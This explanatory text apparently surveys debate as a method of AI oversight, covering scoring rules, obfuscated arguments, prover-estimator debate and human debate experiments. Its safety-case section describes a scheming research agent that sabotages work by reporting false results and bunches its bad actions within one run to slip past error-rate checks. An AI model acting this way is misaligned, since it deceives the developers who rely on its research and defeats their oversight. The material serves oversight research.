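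### 98% against 99.99%

When a conclusion rests on several weak pieces of evidence, a critic can find something wrong with each piece. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a critic can fault a weak point only if the debater overstates it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Their suggestion also raises the question of how to reward a stated probability.

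Barnes and Christiano found that a win or loss is the wrong reward for debaters. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true given everything the debaters know. Alice honestly says 98%, and Bob says 99.99%. If the claim turns out to be true, which happens 98% of the time, Bob wins because his number was closer. Training Alice to win as often as possible would teach her to exaggerate too, and the two would drive each other towards 100%.

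A finer reward doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the judge counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and penalises each debater by the distance between the probability they stated and that value. Alice's average penalty is 0.039 and Bob's is 0.020, so Bob still does better by exaggerating. Distance works in feature debate because the judge compares the answers with an estimate, which would be 0.98 in this example.

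Barnes and Christiano's remedy is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring under which a debater expects to do best by stating what they really believe. One such rule is the logarithmic score. A debater who gives a claim the probability q scores ln q if it is true and ln(1 − q) if it is false. All scores are negative or zero, and higher is better:

| Stated probability | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Expected score |
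|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: 98% | −0.0202 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| Bob: 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

Bob still does better on 98% of such claims, but only by about 0.02 each time. On the other 2%, he does worse by about 5.3. Alice's expected advantage is

0.98 × ln(0.98/0.9999) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ 0.086,

measured in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the honest probability and Bob's, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. Bob can't beat Alice on average with any other number either. If each debater's reward is their own score minus the opponent's, the game is still zero-sum.

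Barnes and Christiano therefore want to train debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning. The advantage takes time to appear, because Bob stays ahead until a claim of this kind turns out to be false, and it takes about 34 such claims to have an even chance of seeing one. A training run with few debates could reward exaggeration by luck.

Ordinary training of language models has a similar problem, since rewarding only correctness gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried a remedy without debate in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model gave an answer and a confidence q. It received 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. The subtracted term is the Brier score, another proper scoring rule.

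The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the new reward cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy hardly changed, at 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with the correctness reward. The questions had reference answers, so nobody had to judge a disputed claim.

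Damani and colleagues also warn against adding a logarithmic score to a reward for correctness. A model that gives an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and states that confidence, gets 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would get 0 for giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the first answer gets 0.25 on average and the second still gets 0. The logarithmic score doesn't create this incentive to answer wrongly if both debaters state a probability for the same claim and only the difference between their scores counts. Both would give an obviously false claim 0%, so neither would gain.

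### When one claim depends on another

Scoring each claim separately can miss what a debater knows about how the claims are related. Suppose Bob argues that claims A and B are both true, and that together they refute Alice's answer. Alice has good reasons to trust her answer, so she is sure that A and B can't both be true, but she doesn't know which one is false. When asked about each claim separately, she can only give it a 50% chance of being true. Bob can give the same probabilities and get the same score. If the judge then multiplies the two probabilities as if the claims were independent, the judge gets a 25% chance that both are true, which Alice knows is impossible.

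Barnes and Christiano's remedy is conditioning, in which both debaters answer each question Bob asks to build his argument on the assumption that his answers to the earlier ones were right. Alice now says that A is 50% likely, and that B is 0% likely if A is true, so the product is correctly 0. For his argument to work, Bob has to give B a substantial probability on the assumption that A is true, and he will lose points if the judge examines that claim. Alice would be wise to say 1% instead of 0%, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that turns out to be true.

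The remedy makes the judge's task harder. If the debate moves to B, the judge must decide whether B would be true given A, even if A is false. This is manageable when A is "the ice weighs one kilogram", but harder when A is a mistaken principle of physics and it is unclear what else would change if it were true. Alice also needs to know how the claims are related. If Bob's argument has a thousand steps and she can't tell where the error is, conditioning alone isn't enough. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol that also uses probabilities, is meant to address that problem.

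### What gets a grade and what the judge must settle

Grading an answer's confidence is different from grading its correctness. Suppose answer A gives each of its ten claims a 90% probability, and nine are true. The stated confidence matches the share of true claims, but the false claim is still the fatal dose, and a confidence score treats it like any other false claim given a 90% probability. A debater who instead gives a proposed dose a 5% chance of being right may be honest, but the patient still doesn't know how much to take.

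The example of 98% against 99.99% is a reason to grade rewards for confidence, but not to give a whole answer a graded accuracy score, because each claim the judge settles is either true or false. Kovařík and Carey's model does grade correctness, but only along one dimension, and a judge who could only say which answer is closer to the truth would lead to the same optimal play. Neither result provides a graded score for a page of medical advice or shows that debate needs one.

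Experimenters may not need confidence scores if the question has a definite answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, the judge decides only whether Alice's original final answer is correct, which suits a mathematics problem better than a diagnosis.

A scoring rule rewards honesty only if the judge settles the claim correctly. If debaters expect mistakes, they score best by predicting the judge's ruling. Suppose the judge rejects 1% of true claims and accepts 1% of false ones. A claim that is 98% likely to be true has about a 97% chance of being ruled true, so 97% is the best number to state. A debater who is rightly 99.99% sure does best to state about 99%. If a judge always accepts claims that appeal to some prejudice, the best probability to state for those claims is 100%, even when they are false.

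According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), random errors by the judge should average out over training, which leaves systematic errors as the main concern. That seems right for a choice between two answers, since the better one still wins more often. But when the answer is a stated probability, even random errors pull the probability that scores best towards 50%. Developers could correct for this if they knew the error rate, but to measure it they would need some claims with known answers.

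Some claims are never settled. For example, a doctor may treat a rash successfully without learning whether it was an allergic reaction. In such cases the judge can only give an estimate, and a scoring rule rewards the debaters for matching it. The scores are only as good as that estimate, which the debate is supposed to improve.

Irving and colleagues describe a further difficulty with chance events. In a debate about a simulation with some randomness at each step, Alice can pick the random outcomes so that every step is plausible but the final result is very unlikely. For example, she could have twenty coin tosses all come up heads. The judge would find nothing wrong with any single toss, although the whole sequence has a chance of about one in a million. Bob could point to the share of heads, but a complicated simulation may have no similar statistic that exposes the problem. He could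 also present another plausible run with a different ending, but a dishonest debater could do the same to discredit a typical result. Irving and colleagues left open how debate should handle such cases.

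## Errors that neither debater can locate

In the debate about the number of primes up to 20, the honest debater always knew which half of the range contained the error. In other debates, a debater can be certain that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Exposing one flaw is enough to win a debate, but an obfuscated argument contains an error that neither debater can locate.

### A factor nobody can find

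*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with large numbers. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows whether a number is prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors of one that isn't. Nobody knows a fast way to factor the product of two large random primes, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this.

Suppose x is such a product, 617 digits long, and Alice claims that it is prime. If x has two factors, the smaller is at most √x, so Alice splits the range from 2 to √x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one is wrong, but he can't tell which without finding out roughly where the factor is. He picks an interval at random. Alice splits it into ten smaller ones, and they continue until they reach a single number.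 The judge divides x by that number, gets a remainder, and Alice wins. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so the lie takes her very little work.

Bob could tell the judge that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves nothing. That would probably be enough here, because the trick is easy to recognise. In other subjects, an obfuscated argument can look just like an honest one, as people who debated physics problems found.

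### One false claim among a thousand

A construction from formal logic hides an error in any argument. Suppose Alice is defending a false claim F. She picks an unrelated statement P that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and supports F with two claims:

- if P is true, then F is true;
- if the claim above is true, then F is true.

Alice's two claims together imply F. In logic, an "if" claim is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. So her first claim is false if P is true, and her second is false if P is false. Exactly one of them is false, and Bob can find it only by learning whether P is true.

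Alice can then split each of the two claims in the same way, using new statements. A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which one is false. (She needs 1,023 statements whose truth neither debater knows.)

If a debate ends at one of these claims, picked at random, the claim is true 99.9% of the time and the judge rules for Alice. If F had been true, all 1,024 claims would have been true and she would have won every time. The verdicts are therefore almost the same for a false conclusion as for a true one, and it would take about 710 debates to have an even chance of catching her once. Averaging over the claims does no better, because the argument would score 0.999 even though its conclusion is false.

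The judge could instead believe Bob when he says there is an error somewhere. But a dishonest Bob can say this about any long, correct argument, and an honest Alice may be unable to prove him wrong without going through all of it.

### Writing the whole argument out

The first repair was to stop following one branch. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice writes out her whole argument, down to steps that a person can judge, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, as in the later protocol with logic gates.

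Bob can find the error by going through the argument himself. If the underlying computation takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows as T log T, only slightly faster than T. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on T. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The method is "doubly" efficient because both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts in a reasonable time.

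Alice can't use the factoring trick under these rules, because she would have to write out more than 10^300 divisions, one for every number up to √x. A debater who honestly argues that x isn't prime can write out the Miller–Rabin calculation in full.

The researchers have in mind uses such as training a model to draft contracts. Every passage of a contract has to be right, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but experts can't read a whole contract for each training label. In doubly-efficient debate, the expert would read only a few sentences, however long the contract. The method suits documents in which any error might be material, but not answers like B, whose errors are only slips.

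The drawback is that Alice has to write everything down before Bob has questioned any of it. For a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works. Some conclusions may not have a written argument short enough for people to check. In such cases, doubly-efficient debate can't start, and the original form of debate is open to obfuscation.

### When people disagree about a step

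People often give different answers to the same question, such as whether a medical study has a clear methodological flaw. In the conference version of the paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) model a human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. A step then has a probability of a "yes" instead of a correct answer, and the debate changes as follows:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes.
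2. The debaters jointly generate a random number that neither of them controls. It decides whether the step counts as a yes, with the probability Alice stated.
3. Bob can stop the debate at any step and challenge her probability.
4. The judge puts the challenged question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her number.
5. If Bob never objects, the result of the last step decides the debate.

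Suppose a researcher wants a review of the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects and about 75% of the raters do find one, Alice wins. The judge now has a graded number, but it measures how far people agree about one study rather than how correct the review is.

Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument, so the proof needs a further condition. Let M be the whole procedure, and let O and O′ be two sets of human judgements. M is K-Lipschitz if

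|P(M gives yes with O) − P(M gives yes with O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question).

A small K means that slightly different judges would reach nearly the same result. The conference version compares the share of yes answers in a yes-or-no survey, which has a small K, with whether the number of yes answers is odd, which does not. If 100 people take part and each answer has a 1% chance of being recorded wrongly, the share will be off by at most about one percentage point on average, but the odd-or-even result will be wrong about 43% of the time.

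When the condition holds, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority raises this to about 98%. The number of human judgements grows with K² and not with the length of the argument, which greatly reduces the judging needed if K is small. The constants in the published protocol are very large, though. Even with K = 1, Alice's number has to be within 1/600 of the measured share, and the judge needs about 20 million answers to the challenged question. Proofs like this rarely aim for small constants, so a practical version could need far fewer judgements.

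The proof covers judges who disagree at random, but not questions that most people get wrong, because it uses the distribution of people's answers as the standard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when judges are wrong on some set of questions. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and concede that this assumption may be too strong.

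### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate goes back to following one branch, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits claims into subclaims and chooses where the debate goes next. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely the subclaims are to be true. In the version of July 2026, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a question with yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
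2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule determines from these whether the claim is true.
4. Bob states a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
5. Another random draw picks one of these combinations, and the rule turns it into a 1 if the claim would then be true and a 0 if not. If Alice said "too low", she receives this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the earlier probability minus the result. "About right" earns nothing. Bob loses whatever she gains.
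6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
7. After d rounds of splitting, the judge decides whether the last claim is true, and this verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose Bob gives the last claim a 90% chance of being true, Alice says that this is too high, and the judge finds the claim false. Alice gains 0.9. If Bob had said 10%, she would have gained only 0.1. In either case, she would have lost the same amount if she had said that his probability was too low. Her reward for being right grows with the size of Bob's error.

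Bob also has to be consistent between rounds. Suppose he gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, and Alice says this is too high and splits the claim into two subclaims that must both be true. If Bob now gives only a 25% chance that both are true, Alice gains 0.65 on average, before a scaling factor that makes later rounds count for more.

Obfuscation no longer gives a debater an advantage under these rules. In the factoring example, Bob says that exactly one of the ten interval claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero. Alice has to pick a claim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says "too high". In the original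 debate, she would have won at least nine times in ten.

This works because Bob gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims, so he can express that the claims can't all be true, as Barnes and Christiano's conditioning also allowed. But the number of combinations doubles with each subclaim, and the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. Alice therefore has to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

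### Stability

A dishonest Bob can misuse the same freedom. Suppose Alice's answer is right and rests on ten true claims, all of them needed. Bob says the answer is certainly wrong. Asked about the ten claims, he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. His numbers are consistent with each other, and whichever claim Alice picks, his error is only 0.1, down from 1 for the whole answer. He can shrink it again at the next split.

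Stability limits how far Bob can do this. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the resulting probability for the conclusion is off by at most ρ × ε. In the example with ten claims, each claim's probability is off by 0.1 and the conclusion's is off by 1, so ρ = 10.

Suppose the conclusion is that most of six studies support a drug, and four of them do. Bob says that exactly one of the four is flawed, each with equal probability. He is off by 1/4 on each study, and the conclusion is off by 1 because three out of six isn't a majority, so ρ = 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get the same value for any large set of studies with a two-thirds majority. If 51 out of 100 studies support the drug, Bob needs only one of the 51 to be flawed, so ρ = 51.

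The protocol makes up for these shrinking errors by multiplying the stakes by ρ in each round. A Bob who lies at the start then loses more later, when he contradicts himself or the judge rules against him, than he gained by lying. But the rewards in the last round can't be larger than 1, so the rewards at the start have to be small. An honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1). With two rounds of splitting (d = 2), it is 1/ρ³:

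| What the conclusion needs | ρ | Guaranteed average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of studies, when two-thirds support it | 4 | 1/64 |
| All of ten claims | 10 | 1/1,000 |
| A majority of studies, when 51% support it | 51 | 1/132,651 |

The smaller the payoff, the more debates it takes to tell honest answers from dishonest ones. In prover-estimator debate, the number grows as ρ^d. If Bob picked subclaims at random in an ordinary debate, it would grow as q^d. When a conclusion needs every subclaim, ρ = q, so prover-estimator debate needs no fewer debates than random picking.

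This complicates the idea that one contested claim can settle a whole answer. That idea best suits answers that need every claim to be true, and those answers are the most fragile under this protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

### What the theorem guarantees

The completeness guarantee applies to an honest Alice. If she can correctly answer the question and every subclaim that comes up, and her splits are ρ-stable, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), even against a Bob with unlimited computing power.

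Soundness is the guarantee against a dishonest Alice. For every strategy she might use, some Bob with not much more computing power can hold her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η is a margin that Bob can reduce by computing more. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, an Alice who answers 80% of questions correctly gets at most 0.0125 + η, while an honest Alice gets at least 0.0156. Developers could therefore use the average payoff to see whether training has worked.

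Soundness holds even when the splits are unstable. If Alice knows the right answer but can only support it with an unstable argument, she loses on average because the protocol doesn't distinguish her from someone using an unstable argument to lie.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two guarantees to show that if Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, Alice answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at the resulting equilibrium, or more than 95% when ε = 1%. The result requires that stability and Alice's ability to answer the subclaims each fail on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. With ε = 1% and two rounds of splitting (d = 2), that is one question in 6,400 for ρ = 4 and one in 100,000 for ρ = 10.

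The soundness proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train him. It constructs him step by step using the true answers, which nobody has. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The preprint had defined stability through conditional probabilities, in which the probability of one subclaim depends on the truth of others. The corrected definition limits Bob's error on each subclaim taken by itself and lets him correlate the errors however he likes. Correlation can make the conclusion fail more often. If a conclusion needs ten claims and each independently has a 10% chance of being false, it fails about 65% of the time. If Bob instead makes exactly one of them false, chosen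 at random, each still has a 10% chance of being false, but the conclusion always fails.

The question at the top of this protocol has a yes-or-no answer, even though the protocol uses numbers throughout. If the question is "Are all the claims in this answer true?", the correct reply is no for both medicine answers, regardless of their shares of 0.9 and 0.6. The payoffs are graded because they measure errors in Bob's probabilities. The 95% figure is a share of questions, not a measure of how correct any one answer is, and a fatal dose could be among the other 5%.

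### How many errors a developer can accept

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* examines when such an error rate would be acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the sketch, a company uses an AI agent for AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for, say, 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger considered is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

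The argument is that sabotage requires some number of bad actions, Z, and that the agent is unlikely to take that many in one run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 1% are bad, so an average run has ten bad actions. If a single bad action is enough to do serious harm, almost every run is dangerous. If Z = 30 and bad actions occur independently, fewer than one run in a million has that many.

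However, a scheming agent might bunch its errors together. An average of ten per run could mean thirty bad actions in a third of the runs and none in the others. The developer therefore needs to know how the errors are spread across runs, as well as the average rate. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from coordinating between runs, but it doesn't prevent the agent from bunching errors within one run.

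The developers would also keep training the agent during use, through debates about its answers and actions. This is reasonable if the agent can do little damage before the next update. The argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can be disastrous, as acknowledged in the sketch. The fatal dose is an example with Z = 1.

As an extra check on the final research paper, a "checker" version of the model debates questions such as "are there untrue claims in this paper?" n times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate misses a false claim 20% of the time, independently of the others, five debates all miss it about 3 times in 10,000. But a sound paper that passes each debate 95% of the time passes all five only 77% of the time. Repetition helps much less if the judge has a systematic blind spot.

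This check catches false claims more reliably than misleading ones. According to the sketch, a paper could mislead with true statements, though debates about the agent's individual actions may catch some of this. The sketch also describes how a prover can use the same word in different senses in different subclaims. In the debate about primes, the honest debater could ask for a definition of "between", but prover-estimator debate has no such step.

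The sketch offers no evidence that real research questions are stable. It argues that this affects usefulness more than safety, because the protocol would return no answer to an unstable question. A larger gap is that nobody knows how to ensure that the debaters try every promising strategy during training, instead of avoiding some to keep them from being reinforced. The sketch suggests that judges may make fewer mistakes about serious errors than about trivial ones, which would make any given error rate less worrying. That is plausible for a fatal dose, which a judge can look up, but less so for sabotage designed to go unnoticed.

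### Rewinding a single prover

Debate assumes that at least one side argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this approach more efficient by using a developer's ability to return an AI model to a saved state, which erases its memory of everything that happened since.

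The prover runs a whole computation that includes many questions to a human judge or a database, and fixes a list of the answers it claims they would give. The verifier, a weaker program in the judge's role, asks about one part of the prover's work, rewinds the prover, and asks about another part. The prover can't adjust its answers to fit each other, because it doesn't know what else the verifier has asked. This lets the verifier check that the listed answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier then asks the real judge or database a random sample of the questions.

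Checking a random sample of answers is enough only if a wrong result requires many wrong answers. Guan and colleagues therefore require the computation to be ε-robust, which means the result stays the same if up to a share ε of the answers change. The number of questions for the real judge grows as 1/ε. If ε is 10% and the result is wrong, 11 random questions miss all the wrong answers less than a third of the time.

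The protocol removes the assumption of a truthful debater, but it replaces stability with a similar condition. A two-thirds majority of a large set of studies can withstand errors in nearly a sixth of them, but an argument that needs all of its 1,024 claims fails if one is wrong, so the verifier would have to check about a thousand. Rewinding also requires the prover to do the whole computation, so it doesn't save work the way following one branch does. The judge has to give a fixed answer to each question, which rules out the random disagreement that doubly-efficient debate allows. The guarantee also fails if a cheating prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

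Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST. Their judge took six pixels of an image as input and classified whether they came from a particular digit, and the computation took a majority vote over many random sets of six. With 67 million votes, the verifier queried the judge only about 76 times and took about an eighth as long as running the whole computation. The prover took about 60 times as long as the computation. A majority vote over random samples is close to an ideal case for robustness, so the experiment shows the possible savings but not how often real questions would qualify.

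In one motivating example, a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and says whether the company broke each of many laws. The theorem covers answers with many parts, but under it a single wrong entry makes the whole list incorrect. A model that is right about 49 of 50 laws fails, just like one that is wrong about all of them.

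## Debates between people

The theorems about debate replace the judge with a program that never loses track of an argument. In 2019 and 2020, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI ran debates with people as debaters and judges, and had to rewrite the rules several times. If a layperson hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look, the physicist has little reason to get them right. Rules that reward the physicist for honest answers might also work for training an AI system, which gave the researchers a practical reason to study people. They thought that if they couldn't find such rules for human experts, AI systems with expert knowledge would probably be hard to train too.

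### Physics puzzles

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful use of concepts but little mathematics. One example is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same. In each debate, one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

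The team had first planned a more modest test, in which many online workers would read transcripts. Their accuracy would be compared with how well they did before reading anything and after reading one explanation that might be right or wrong. The team gave this up, partly because the workers rushed. But smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate weren't reliable either. The 90% target reflected a view that honest debaters should have a clear and systematic advantage, not just a small statistical one.

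Barnes and colleagues describe failures in their debates and how they fixed them, but give no final rate of correct verdicts. Their debates are therefore better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often debate works.

The team wanted questions with one clearly right answer for anybody who understood the problem, so none of the answers was meant to be partly right. Several promising questions failed this test when somebody writing the dishonest argument found a reasonable case for a different answer. A question about the odd behaviour of slinkies failed because nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation for the behaviour, even though videos show it. Mixed answers appeared only inside the debates, where dishonest arguments combined true claims with false ones.

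### From free text to a single claim

In the early debates, the debaters took turns writing free-form text of up to 350 characters. The honest debater was supposed to focus on the flaw in the other side's argument, but the dishonest debater often evaded the objection. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and added a new question to change the subject. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and the debaters ended up repeating their most convincing points.

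The dishonest debater could also choose a misleading way to break the problem down. An honest debater who only attacked that argument did worse than one who could present an explanation of their own. The team therefore had both sides build an argument and both sides attack. By the end of 2019 a debate went as follows:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.
2. At the same time, each writes two to four supporting claims, with 250 characters for the whole argument.
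3. Each may object to the other's claims or to the way they fit together.
4. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
5. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, which starts again at step 1.
6. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

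The team let the dishonest debater choose the objection at step 5, because rules that worked even then would be safer to rely on.

The judge also needs to know what a concession means. If the debaters concede every objection, the rules tell the judge to assume that each objection would probably have succeeded. The team was fairly sure that this assumption was wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success, so many objections will be weak.

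### "Better" in place of "true"

Under these rules, the judge decides whether the final claim together with the objection is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone, not whether the claim is true. In 2020 the team changed this to a comparison of two answers to the same question, because it can be hard to say whether a claim is true. In a standard example from philosophy, people disagree about whether "The King of France is bald" is false, since France has no king. But if the question is whether the King of France is bald, "France has no king" is plainly a better answer than "yes".

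These two comparisons treat mixed answers differently. Suppose answer B gives the right dose of a medicine but the wrong colour for the tablets, and a debater objects to the colour. The correction makes B more accurate and slightly more helpful, so the objection wins. An objection to the fatal dose in answer A wins in the same way. Almost any true correction improves an answer, so this wording is nearly as strict as a rule that one flaw is enough to defeat an answer. If the judge instead compares A with B, B can win despite its four slips.

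Deciding which option is "better" still involves part of the work of grading. As with Alaska and Bali, the judge only has to put two options in order, but accuracy and helpfulness can conflict. Correcting "8,800 metres" to "8,849 metres" makes a statement about Mount Everest more accurate, but is no more useful to somebody who only wanted a rough idea. The judge has to weigh accuracy against helpfulness without a rule for doing so. Researchers who weight claims by importance have to write the weights down, but these judges don't, and two judges may use different weights.

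The comparison is easier than grading a whole answer because it covers only the few short claims in the last round. But that round decides the whole debate, so a judge who barely prefers one side has the same effect on the outcome as a judge who finds the other side absurd.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

Under the rules, judges must assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A judge who finds compelling evidence of a lie should therefore rule against the liar, however good the rest of the argument is. If both debaters accept a claim, the judge can take it as true. The assumption is meant to save the judge from weighing the overall strength of two arguments, which Barnes and colleagues consider much harder than spotting a lie.

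Both debaters may in fact be lying, but the team argues that this doesn't change optimal play. To see why, suppose each debater can tell no lies, one lie or many lies, and that the judge's habits give Alice the following chances of winning (the figures are invented):

| | Bob tells no lies | Bob tells one lie | Bob tells many lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice tells no lies | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Alice tells one lie | 30% | 50% | 50% |
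| Alice tells many lies | 10% | 50% | 50% |

An honest debater beats either kind of liar more than half the time, which is enough to make honesty optimal. If Bob lies, Alice can win more than half the time by being honest, and Bob can do the same if Alice lies. Their chances of winning add up to 100%, so they can't both be winning more than half the time. Whenever either of them lies, at least one would gain by changing strategy, so the only equilibrium is for both to be honest. The four figures for debates between two liars don't affect this result. Honesty would still be optimal if the judge tossed a coin in those debates, as in the table.

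Those four figures do matter in training, because early debates may all fall in that corner of the table, where Alice gains nothing by going from many lies to one. Barnes and colleagues call this a "lack of a gradient" towards honesty, and say they haven't fully resolved how the assumption would affect training. A judge who favoured the debater with fewer or less serious lies would reward partial improvement. But that judge would have to compare two flawed arguments, which the assumption was supposed to avoid.

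The physics debates couldn't show how serious this is, because the team had made the assumption true by design when they told one debater to be honest.

Long answers will usually contain a false claim, even if nobody means to deceive. A judge who sees that a claim is wrong often can't tell whether the debater lied or made a mistake. A different problem arises when the debaters share a mistake. If both answers name the same wrong inventor, neither debater can attack the other's claim without exposing their own, and the judge accepts it. A fact-checker who compared each claim with a source would catch the error.

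### True claims that mislead

When an argument misleads using only true claims, the honest debater has no false claim to choose for the next round. In 2020, the team addressed this with a meta-debate, which let the debaters in each round also dispute which answer was better given that round's questions and answers.

For example, in a debate about the biography that combines two men called Dick Hanley, an honest debater would accept the years of birth and death, since each is correct for one of the men. They would choose the meta-question and argue that the dates belong to different people. The next round would be about whether the swimmer and the football man are the same person, which a judge can check.

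This is an advantage over averaging if the opponent notices the trick and can explain it. However, the judge has to consider several claims together to answer the meta-question, which brings back some of the weighing that recursion was meant to remove. The judge can manage this with two to four claims. For a biography with fifty facts, somebody would need to group the facts first, and the grouping could itself be misleading.

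### What "the iceberg" means

A claim can also be partly right because it has two readings. In one physics debate, a debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, or the ice and the air inside it. More of the ice is under water once the air has gone, but the ice and the air together displaced the same amount of water before it escaped, so the water level doesn't change and nothing spills.

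The dishonest debater can switch between these readings. If the opponent denies that the displacement increases, the debater claims to have meant the ice alone. If the opponent denies that this makes the water spill over, the debater claims to have meant the ice and the air. In practice, honest debaters couldn't reliably explain the switch within the character limit. The judge can't simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters have the same limit and are often ambiguous too.

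A grader might give such a claim half marks. The OpenAI team wanted to force the debater who made it to choose one reading, which would then be right or wrong. They used cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient reading. In the example, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air. If the copy picks the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it picks both, the honest debater points out that the air escapes and doesn't sink. The debater can ask the same question about ten times, and if the copies disagree, the judge sees the contradiction.

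The judge spends time on the questioning only if a debater quotes from it. In theory, the questioning also extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. Complexity theorists believe NEXP is larger, and it includes problems whose solutions are too long for anyone to write out.

People can't be copied as AI models can, so Barnes and colleagues proposed that any human debater surprised by an answer could return to the earlier round and replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. The team also thought that the game might have no equilibrium, because copies of the same debater have to agree with each other while staying unpredictable to an opponent who is another copy. Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments either.

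### Judging a story without reading it

Researchers at New York University later measured how much debate helps judges (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*). They used hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge hadn't. Each question had one right answer and one wrong answer, and the researchers assigned one to each debater. The debaters wrote freely and could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software verified as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. Most of the 19 participants were undergraduates from the university's debate team.

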